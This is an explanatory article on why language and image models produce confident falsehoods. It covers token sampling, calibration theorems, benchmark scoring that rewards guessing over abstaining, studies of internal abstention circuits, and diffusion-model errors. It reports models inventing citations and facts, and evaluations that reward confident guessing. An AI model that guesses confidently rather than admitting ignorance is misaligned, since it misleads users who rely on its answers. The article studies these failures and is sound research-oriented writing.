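# How generative AI models fail, and the analogies used to describe it

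## What these models do and what counts as a failure

Generative models are computer programs that learn from a large number of examples and then produce new text, images or sound resembling them. ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI opened to the public at the end of November 2022, runs on one. That December Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist in Zurich who did her doctorate in physics, asked it about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phenomenon she had made up. ChatGPT gave such a specific account, with citations, that she checked whether the phenomenon was real after all. It was not, and the citations credited well-known physicists with papers that did not exist, she told a reporter in WHYY's *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you*.

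### How a language model writes

A language model is a generative model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the pieces need not match syllables or meanings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K.

Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Companies exclude the least likely tokens from the draw. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, does this to avoid nonsensical output. It keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, according to its September 2025 engineering report, *A postmortem of three recent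 issues*.

A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. At temperature 1 the software uses these probabilities unchanged, and four answers in ten are wrong. At any other positive temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Canberra's probability rises to 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.47 at a temperature of 2. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, which is Canberra here but would be Sydney every time if training had given Sydney the highest probability.

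No step in this loop looks up a fact. Many current products search the web or run a calculation before answering, but the results enter the loop as more text, and the model continues from them in the same way.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives a very large amount of text, and at each position the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. The penalty doesn't measure truth, so a true sentence gets a high probability only to the extent that the training text makes it likely.

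Post-training turns the resulting "base model" into one that answers questions. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate sample dialogues, then train it on ratings of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. The ratings can also come from another AI model, or from a program that checks, for example, whether code passes its tests. Kalai and colleagues say such methods reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in the output, and they attribute much of the remaining guessing to evaluations that give no credit for "I don't know".

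### How a diffusion model makes an image

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. During training, software adds noise to real captioned pictures, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide almost everything. A neural network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new image, the generator starts with pure noise and a user's prompt. The network estimates the noise, the generator subtracts part of that estimate, and the process repeats. The broad layout forms in the early steps and the fine texture in later ones. Each step moves the image towards what pictures with such a caption tend to look like, but no step compares it with the actual place or object. A video of Scotland's Glenfinnan Viaduct made by Sora, OpenAI's video generator, looks like a travel film but shows two railway tracks where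 the real viaduct has one.

### Failures that look like successes

In all these cases, the failure is output that looks trustworthy but is not. Kalai and colleagues call such output "plausible falsehoods", but plausibility has become a weak test because nearly everything current models write is fluent. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) therefore require confidence instead, and count a response as confident if it does not openly express uncertainty. They do this because an error stated confidently gives the reader no cue to check it.

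Other failures are breakdowns that readers can hardly miss. On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began answering in nonsensical word sequences, which OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces to a bug in the step that chooses tokens. In August 2025 a faulty configuration at Anthropic put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The line between visible breakdowns and less obvious failures is not always sharp, though. Another Anthropic bug during the same weeks sometimes excluded the most likely token from selection, and the company's tests failed to catch the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

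Refusal also does not count as a failure. A model that declines to help with a weapon may annoy the user, but it does not mislead anyone. Deliberate misuse does not count either, because a model that writes a fake product review on request is working properly, even though the user's purpose is dishonest.

Kubacka's test differs from that last case because she asked for an explanation, not fiction. Although the falsehood began with her, the answer counts as a failure, since a reader who didn't know about the trick would have believed it. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 10,923 test prompts, applies the same standard. Some of its prompts ask about the "famous meeting" of two people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and any answer that confirms the meeting counts as an error.

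### Kinds of error

A factual error conflicts with the world, while an unfaithful output conflicts with the source the user supplied or is not supported by it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In the first, an answer says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. In the second, a summary says that a company "exceeded" forecasts, when the article said it had missed them.

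A model's reply can be true and still contradict the source it was given. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then asked where Holmes lives. It would be true to reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, but that contradicts the sentence. Researchers who study summaries might count this reply as an error, while those who study general question answering might not. In summaries, Ravichander and colleagues count every statement that the source does not support as an error, even if it is correct.

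Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by requiring the evaluator to declare in advance a reference world that fixes what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for which source takes precedence in a conflict. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and a single false claim makes the output a hallucination. This usefully exposes hidden assumptions but does not remove the disagreement. Ravichander and colleagues would count a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts as a hallucination. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, that claim would normally be unknown and so would not count, unless the evaluator has declared that whatever the source omits is false.

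Errors also differ in where they come from. A model can repeat a falsehood from its training text, or it can produce an answer that no text contained. Ravichander and colleagues looked for both by searching large text collections for models' errors. Models writing computer code often called on software packages missing from the public index, but many of these names occurred in the collections, including 21 of 29 for Llama-3-70B. Often the name was correct in its original place, for instance as a private module in somebody's project, and became false only outside it. For the imaginary meetings, the two people's names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably not copied the meeting from anywhere.

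Wrong answers about where US senators had studied fit neither description well, because the correct university was often in the text. These searches are only suggestive. Meta has not published Llama's training data, so the searches covered a public collection of web pages instead, and finding a phrase in a collection does not prove that it caused the error.

In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, invented a skin condition, "bixonimania", and uploaded two fake studies of it. Within weeks, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were presenting the disease as real, Victor Tangermann reports in Futurism. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she invented a university and a researcher to make the text credible to software and to human readers. The models' false claims about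 bixonimania originated in text someone else had written. It is less clear whether the models learned that text in training, since weeks are a short time for a training run and a web search could have fetched the studies directly.

Errors also differ in how consistently they recur when a model is asked the same question again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. With identical instructions, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. A common misconception from the training text, by contrast, tends to recur on every try. Asking again can therefore expose an inconsistent error, but it can also make a repeated error seem confirmed. Consistency also depends partly on the settings. At temperature zero, an error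 that would otherwise appear only sometimes can appear every time.

Two papers co-authored by Yarin Gal of Oxford use "confabulation" for different kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use it for wrong answers that no rephrasing, change of instruction or sampling setting will correct. If some variant does produce the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the mistake people make when they say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark, although they know it was Noah.

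| What happens over repeated tries, after a wrong first answer | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time, never the right one | confabulation | confabulation |
| The same wrong answer each time | not a confabulation | confabulation |

The middle row is based on a real case. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

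### Calibration and abstention

DeepSeek-V3 could have produced "I don't know" instead of an answer, which is called an abstention. Abstentions are most useful when a model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be correct.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues use the common comparison with a weather forecaster. On the days when she announces a 70 percent chance of rain, it should rain about 70 percent of the time. If a model gives a hundred answers with 90 percent confidence and seventy are right, the gap is twenty points. Researchers often group answers by confidence and average the gaps across groups, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error. It doesn't measure how much a model knows. A forecaster who announces 30 percent every morning in a town where it rains on three days in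 ten is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

A model's confidence can be the probability it computes for its answer or a figure it writes in its response, and the two can differ. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, show that the computed probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often the answers were correct after pretraining, but matched noticeably less well after reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies that found the same decline. It also cites one study that found that the written figures of post-trained models track accuracy better than their computed probabilities do, and another that found that the written figures are still too high.

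A well-calibrated model can sensibly answer when its confidence is above some threshold and abstain when it is below. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and responded "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but few people would want to use it.

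### Definitions and the numbers that depend on them

Computer vision researchers once used "hallucination" approvingly for the filling in of missing detail. The word now covers most of the errors above, and different authors define it differently. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched fourteen databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. From 3,753 records they extracted 333 definitions of "AI hallucination" as applied to language models, some of them borrowed from earlier work. They found no agreed definition and little agreement on its characteristics. Within machine translation alone, one paper defined hallucination as output that is fluent but unrelated to the input, another as output that is fluent but inadequate, and a third as translations that are "abnormal and unrelated". Papers on health mostly used the word for departures from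 established fact, while papers on summarising text mostly used it for departures from the source.

The survey may have missed some definitions or summarized them poorly, because the team cut some 17,000 Google Scholar results to 89 by requiring exact phrases and used ChatGPT to extract the key points of each field's definitions. Such errors are unlikely to have produced agreement where there was none, however, and later work supports the same conclusion. When Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they also questioned, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said that they had done so in their own work.

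The definition of hallucination matters because people publish percentages that depend on it. Liu and colleagues ask what it means to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". Suppose a developer trains a summariser to leave out background facts that are missing from the article. The number of unfaithful statements falls, even if all those facts were true and the number of factual errors stays the same.

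The treatment of abstentions can change the figures as much. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. The first answers all of them and gets 30 wrong. The second answers 60, gets 6 wrong and abstains on the other 40. The first model's error rate is 30 percent whether the evaluator divides by questions or by answers given, while the second's is 6 percent of questions or 10 percent of answers. If the evaluator counts abstentions as failures, the second model's failure rate rises to 46 percent, and the more cautious model looks worse.

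## Why language models state falsehoods fluently

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, all of them possible dates in the format he had asked for. Date formats follow a rule, and training text contains so many examples that a model rarely breaks it. But a model could train on everyone else's birthday and still be unable to infer Kalai's, because birthdays follow no rule. Pretraining applies the same penalty to errors in the format and errors in the birthday, and the model produces both the format and the birthday with equal fluency.

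### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023) formalized this observation mathematically in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They consider "arbitrary" facts, whose truth nobody could work out from the rest of the training text. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A model that predicts sentences about such facts well is useful in a phone keyboard, where it can suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". If the same model writes such sentences, most of them will be false, because the false statements it could make about people's lunches far outnumber the true ones.

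How often this happens depends on how much the training text leaves out, which can be estimated from the text itself. A collection might contain 100 million correct statements of people's birthdays, including 20 million about people who appear only once. If you checked each statement against all the others, you would find no other mention of the person's birthday in 20 million cases. So one more statement from the same source would concern somebody new about 20 percent of the time. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

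A model that only predicts this text will learn that a date follows each name. For someone missing from the collection, it has no basis for favouring any date, so its best prediction gives all 365 the same probability. The software then picks one at random, which is wrong 364 times in 365. If users ask about people as often as the source writes about them, missing people account for 20 percent of the questions, and just under 20 percent of all answers are false. The facts that appear once serve only to estimate how much is missing, and a large model may well reproduce them correctly.

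Kalai and Vempala's bound holds with 99 percent probability over the choice of training text:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. Calibration in this theorem means that the model's probabilities match the frequencies of real text, not that its confidence matches its accuracy. Statements that the model produces once in a million times, for example, should on average make up about a millionth of real text. For posts about lunches, the last two terms are tiny, so if half of the posts occur only once, about half of those that a calibrated model writes should be false. For birthdays, there are only 364 false dates for each true one, which makes the third term 0.82 and the bound useless.

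### Generating and recognising

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues closed that gap with a more general result. They compare writing with what ought to be an easier task, which is to label statements as valid or invalid. Half the test statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the labelling. Let E be the number of possible errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then:

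error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The term δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up. When the model answers questions, V and E are the numbers of valid and invalid answers to a single question.

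In the birthday example, E is 364. The model gives each date for a missing person a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid, including the right one. It therefore mislabels 20 percent of the valid half of the test, or 10 percent of the whole test. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.5 percent. With δ at zero, doubling the 10 percent and subtracting V/E gives a minimum error rate of 19.5 percent. The actual rate is 19.9 percent.

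The factor of two comes from the proof, which treats statements above and below the threshold separately. The model produces each false statement above the threshold with probability greater than 1/E, but that statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. Below the threshold, the mislabelled statements are valid. A calibrated model puts about as much probability there as real text does. The few valid statements below the threshold get at most 1/E each, which is too little to account for all of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

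Pretraining tends to make δ small. If multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would bring the model closer to the text, it would also lower the training penalty, so training pushes the model that way. This argument applies to any program that learns to match the distribution of a large body of text, even if every sentence in that text is true. The program doesn't have to predict one token at a time.

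From this inequality Kalai and colleagues derive a new version of the once-seen-fact result, which also allows for questions and for abstentions:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. With 100 million birthdays, the third term subtracts 1.5 percentage points, and a calibrated model must get at least 18 percent wrong. With one million, it subtracts almost 12 points, and the minimum falls below 8 percent. With ten thousand, the theorem guarantees no minimum. The guarantee shrinks because chance weakens the proof for small collections, which doesn't imply that models trained on them make up fewer answers.

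### How well the theory fits real models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with simple models that choose each word based on the previous one. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often records repeated. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records the models produced rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The two shares don't have to be equal under the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

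They then deliberately made models worse calibrated by repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples. This concentrated probability on the repeated facts and cut false output by up to 40 percent, with a significant reduction in six of eight configurations. The result has some practical interest because developers usually remove duplicates from training text. Miao and Kearns also found the link between rare facts and invention in transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, when they fine-tuned them on short biographies. That setup is very different from pretraining on much of the web. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently the two people whose theorem it tests.

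Invented references fit the theory less well, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge. Authors advertise their work, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on a CV, a university page and several indexes. Few real titles should therefore occur only once in the training data, yet models became notorious for making titles up. The likelier cause is that the network stores titles badly, since it has to hold many other kinds of information in the same parameters. It is less reliable than a simple database built from the same text.

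A model can also be the wrong kind for the task. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind", because "She" is too far back. If such sentences are equally common for men and women, the model gets at least half of the endings wrong, however much text it trains on.

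Teresa Kubacka asked about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", of which no true account existed. Kalai and Vempala mention a similar prompt, "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". People who write an opening like this almost never go on to say that they don't know the names, so a model that predicts text well will supply some.

### Tests that reward guessing

All of this concerns the base model. Post-training could in principle teach it to abstain whenever it would otherwise invent something, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how the usual scoring of models discourages abstaining.

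Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of answering a question correctly. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then scores 0.3 points on average and an abstention scores nothing, so guessing scores higher, as it would even with a 1 percent chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, and the model should abstain.

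If an error loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only when confidence is above a threshold t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. The examiner can get the same effect without penalizing errors by giving partial credit for abstentions, which would be 0.75 points for the 75 percent threshold.

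Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another AI model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4 and a fair reply containing factual errors scores 5 or 6, so a made-up answer can score higher than an honest "I don't know".

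Counting only correct answers ranks OpenAI's o4-mini above its GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, by 20.6 percent to 16.0 percent. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8 percent of the questions and GPT-5-mini to 20.8 percent, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the rest. Subtracting one point for each error would give o4-mini a score of −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini −5. When Kalai and colleagues instructed the models always to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini 20.2 percent, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test had come from abstaining.

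The survey of tests shows what developers would gain by building models that guess, but it contains no evidence of how any company chose between two versions of a model. Training experiments test more directly whether scoring causes guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. The reward can therefore change the behaviour, as the incentive explanation requires.

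Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, as many human exams do. They tested this on four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), together with a safeguard in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, with no rule stated, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5's fell from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated that an error would lose the equivalent of one point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models' scores also rose.

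The paper reports gains even where errors carried no penalty, but that test used a modified safeguard, which had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The results with higher penalties are harder to reconcile with the incentive explanation. When each error lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, although the question stated the penalty. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher. Either the models were far too confident or training had left them with a habit of answering that the instruction didn't undo. New scoring rules would have to influence training to fix either problem, and stating them in the prompt wouldn't do much.

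Instructions can also make a model abstain too often. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a 50-question test in which two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were told to abstain when evidence was lacking. They stopped giving unsupported answers, but they also declined 10 percent of the questions they could have answered.

### The circuit for known names

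A model that abstains selectively needs some internal signal that separates questions it can answer from those it can't. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. Individual artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each usually plays a part in many unrelated tasks, so the team trained a substitute that imitates much of the model's internal computation with 30 million "features". A feature is a unit that is active only occasionally, often for a recognisable concept such as Texas or a rhyme. The team then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

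The substitute only approximates the real model, so a path traced in it is a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the experimenters suppress or add features in the real model and check whether the output changes as predicted. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude continued with "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed the features for Texas and added those for California, it continued with "Sacramento". The model had evidently represented the state as an intermediate step in producing the capital.

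The team used the same tools to find a mechanism that affects whether Claude answers or declines. Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, but "known entity" circuits override that default, sometimes when they should not, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. Michael Jordan's name activates the features for known people, which suppress the refusal, so Claude answers. Errors can arise when a name is only moderately well known. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the fact the user wants. In that case, the model produces the most plausible continuation, even though it is made up.

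This fits the statistical argument. A name can occur thousands of times in the training text while a given fact about its owner occurs once or never, so familiarity with the name is a poor guide to whether the text contains the fact. It also helps explain why a question about a complete stranger can be less likely to draw a false answer than one about a minor celebrity.

However, the evidence comes from selected cases in one small model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say the published examples are successes and capture only a fraction of what the model does.

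Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision more systematically, in ten open models from five families. They used questions with no known answer, reading passages that lacked the answer, and chains of reasoning with one supporting document removed. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention. In 97.6 percent of cases, the model went on to do whichever of the two had the higher score.

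In a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference was larger for the answerable one about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. So the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. Even so, they leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst.

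Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each component of the network and training the gates so that the model would answer or abstain as appropriate. The components that mattered, about 5 percent of the network, were those whose gates were hard to open or close. Those that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Amplifying the first group tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the second group even a thousandfold hardly reduced the unsupported answers.

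Claude refuses by default until it recognizes the subject, whereas in these models the tendency to answer builds up first and uncertainty appears late. The difference may come from post-training, since Anthropic trains its products to decline in some cases, or from the questions, many of which involved no famous name. Either way, the models fail partly in how they use the information they have. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program on the activity of the components they had found, and it was 12 percentage points more accurate than the models themselves at determining when to abstain. The ten models are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but the gain also appeared in some with around 30 billion. Researchers disagree about whether such a signal amounts to an internal representation of truth.

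### Copied falsehoods, search and reasoning

Some falsehoods come from the training text itself, not from gaps in it. In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They called a model's repetition of such errors "imitative falsehoods". Better prediction does not prevent these, because if most of the text on a subject repeats a myth, repeating it lowers the model's training penalty. In post-training, human raters can easily correct a well-known myth, but a newer or more obscure falsehood, such as bixonimania, may get past them.

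Post-training can also add errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and others in which training a finished model on facts that were new to it first reduced false answers, then increased them.

Web search is the most direct way to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, because the fact no longer has to be stored in the network. Several studies have found that models produce fewer fabrications when they can search. But a search can return false information or nothing conclusive. If it finds nothing conclusive, the model has to rely on the network again, and right-or-wrong scoring still favours guessing over admitting uncertainty.

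Step-by-step reasoning fixes a different group of errors. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other models from early 2025 gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as four tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, writes out its reasoning before answering. It spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer of one.

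However, reasoning step by step cannot supply a fact the model lacks. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. None searched the web, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek, with its reasoning mode on, gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

### Are such errors inevitable?

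"AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating" was the title of a 2024 Scientific American article by Lauren Leffer, and others have argued the same. This is trivially true in one sense, because most language models give every string of tokens a probability above zero, so they could in theory produce any falsehood. But that probability may be so small that nobody ever sees it happen, and the dispute is about how often models state falsehoods.

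Kalai and Vempala expressly deny having shown that hallucination is inevitable, despite the "must" in their title. Their theorem assumes that the training documents are independent samples from one unchanging source, that each contains at most one fact and no errors, and that nobody can infer the missing facts from those in the documents. It also defines a fact simply as a statement that the source could contain, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, presumably even a true one.

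Most of these simplifications give no reason to expect fewer falsehoods from real models. Errors in the training text and prompts unlike anything in it should produce more of them, and the theorem only sets a minimum. The theorem also doesn't cover many kinds of error. There is no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to contradict an article it is summarising, since the rules or the article are available to check.

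The most important assumption is calibration. In the example of the 100 million birthdays, a model that answers "I don't know" about everyone missing from the collection makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem. The collection always gives a date, but for these people the model puts all its probability on a response that never occurs there, so δ is 0.20, and subtracting it brings the minimum error rate below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable "only for base models". Post-training doesn't have to preserve the match with ordinary text, and GPT-4's calibration got worse after OpenAI post-trained it.

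Adding many instances of "I don't know" to the pretraining text does not remove the minimum error rate in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. The people who wrote the text abstained when they themselves did not know, and a model that matches the text will abstain about as often as they did, not whenever it lacks the information itself.

Other theorems, in work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan and by Alkis Kalavasis and others, concern the tradeoff between avoiding errors and producing a broad range of output. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. Abstaining narrows the range, which makes the model less useful but adds no false output. In the summary that OpenAI published with their paper, Kalai and colleagues accept that accuracy will never reach 100 percent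 because some questions have no available answer.

A useful model that almost never invents facts is therefore mathematically possible, but it would have to detect the gaps in its own knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues' models did this only moderately well, and GPT-4o's caution led it to decline questions it could have answered. Falsehoods copied from training data are even harder to catch this way, because a model that was trained on the same misconception thousands of times has no gap to detect. It will repeat the error as fluently and consistently as it states a fact.

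## How image generators produce convincing but wrong pictures

The Sora video of the Glenfinnan Viaduct has other errors besides the second track. Its trains run on the right, although British trains normally keep left. The steam engine has an extra chimney, the carriages vary in length, and one carriage bends as it rounds a curve.

The second track looks right in every detail, and many viaducts have two tracks, so only a viewer who knows this one would notice the mistake. Each chimney also looks right, but there is one too many. Any short stretch of the bending carriage looks normal, although real carriages don't bend. In another Sora clip, a walking woman's left and right legs swap places twice within a minute. Futurism pointed this out and suggested that OpenAI may have missed it.

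OpenAI has not released Sora's network, so outsiders can't trace these errors inside it. But OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes Sora as a diffusion model, and researchers have worked out how similar errors arise in smaller ones.

### Correct patches, wrong picture

An image generator that learned its training task perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures, as Kamb and Ganguli explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024). At each step, a perfect noise estimate pulls the unfinished picture towards the training pictures it could have come from, and most strongly towards the most likely ones. As the picture gets closer to one of them, the pull towards that one grows until the picture matches it. A generator that makes new pictures has therefore learned its task imperfectly, and the same imperfection causes some of its errors.

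Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which compute the change to each pixel from a small window around it, and worked out the best noise estimate such a network could make. With that estimate, each patch of the picture moves towards some patch in the training data, but distant patches can move towards different training pictures. If the training set consists of one all-black and one all-white picture, a perfect model would produce only those two pictures. A local model with a window of three pixels by three instead produces an enormous number of black-and-white patterns, in which every pixel has the majority colour of the nine pixels in its window.

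The theory also predicts what real networks produce from a given starting noise. For the best-matching network on each of four picture collections, the median r² between prediction and output was about 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). The theory also predicted the trousers with three legs and tops with three arms that the networks produced. In the late steps, the window shrinks to less than about five pixels, so two distant regions can each develop into a leg without the calculation for either one including how many legs there are.

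Most current image generators also have attention layers, which carry information between distant parts of a picture. The theory predicted the output of a small network with attention less accurately, and the median r² fell to 0.77. The network often produced a coherent object where the theory predicted a patchwork, so attention evidently helps make the parts of a picture fit together.

Image generators that use attention can still fail to learn how the parts of a picture should relate. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on pictures of four handwritten digits in which the top two and the bottom two had the same sum, such as 2 + 9 and 7 + 4. The training set included 470 of the 670 such combinations. Both models learned to draw clear digits, but only 20.6 percent of the pictures from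 a convolutional network with attention followed the rule. For a transformer, which relies on attention throughout, the figure was about 90 percent, but almost all of those pictures repeated combinations from the training set. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the transformer's pictures showed a correct new combination.

Another of their experiments makes the reason clearer. Each training picture showed 16 left and right brackets, with an even number of each. Even knowing 14 of the brackets doesn't help predict the next one, and a network can remove most of its training error by drawing each bracket well without regard to the others. The model did this, and about half of its pictures obeyed the rule, the same share as expected by chance.

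In a photograph of a hand, neighbouring parts carry a lot of information about each other. But a sixth finger next to a fifth looks much like a fifth next to a fourth, so you can only spot the error by counting the fingers.

### Mode interpolation

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) traces convincing but wrong pictures to gaps in the training data. Valid examples form clusters, called modes, and diffusion models sometimes produce samples from the regions between them, where no valid example lies.

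A noise estimate is equivalent to an estimate of the "score function", which gives the direction in which a noisy example becomes more probable, and how steeply. Suppose the examples are single numbers in two equal clusters around 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Near the end of generation, the true score is about −189 at 0.49, a strong push towards 0, and about +189 at 0.51, an equally strong push towards 1. Neural networks learn gradual changes more easily than sudden jumps, so the learned score changes more slowly and is too weak around the midpoint. Some samples there hardly move and end up in the gap between the clusters.

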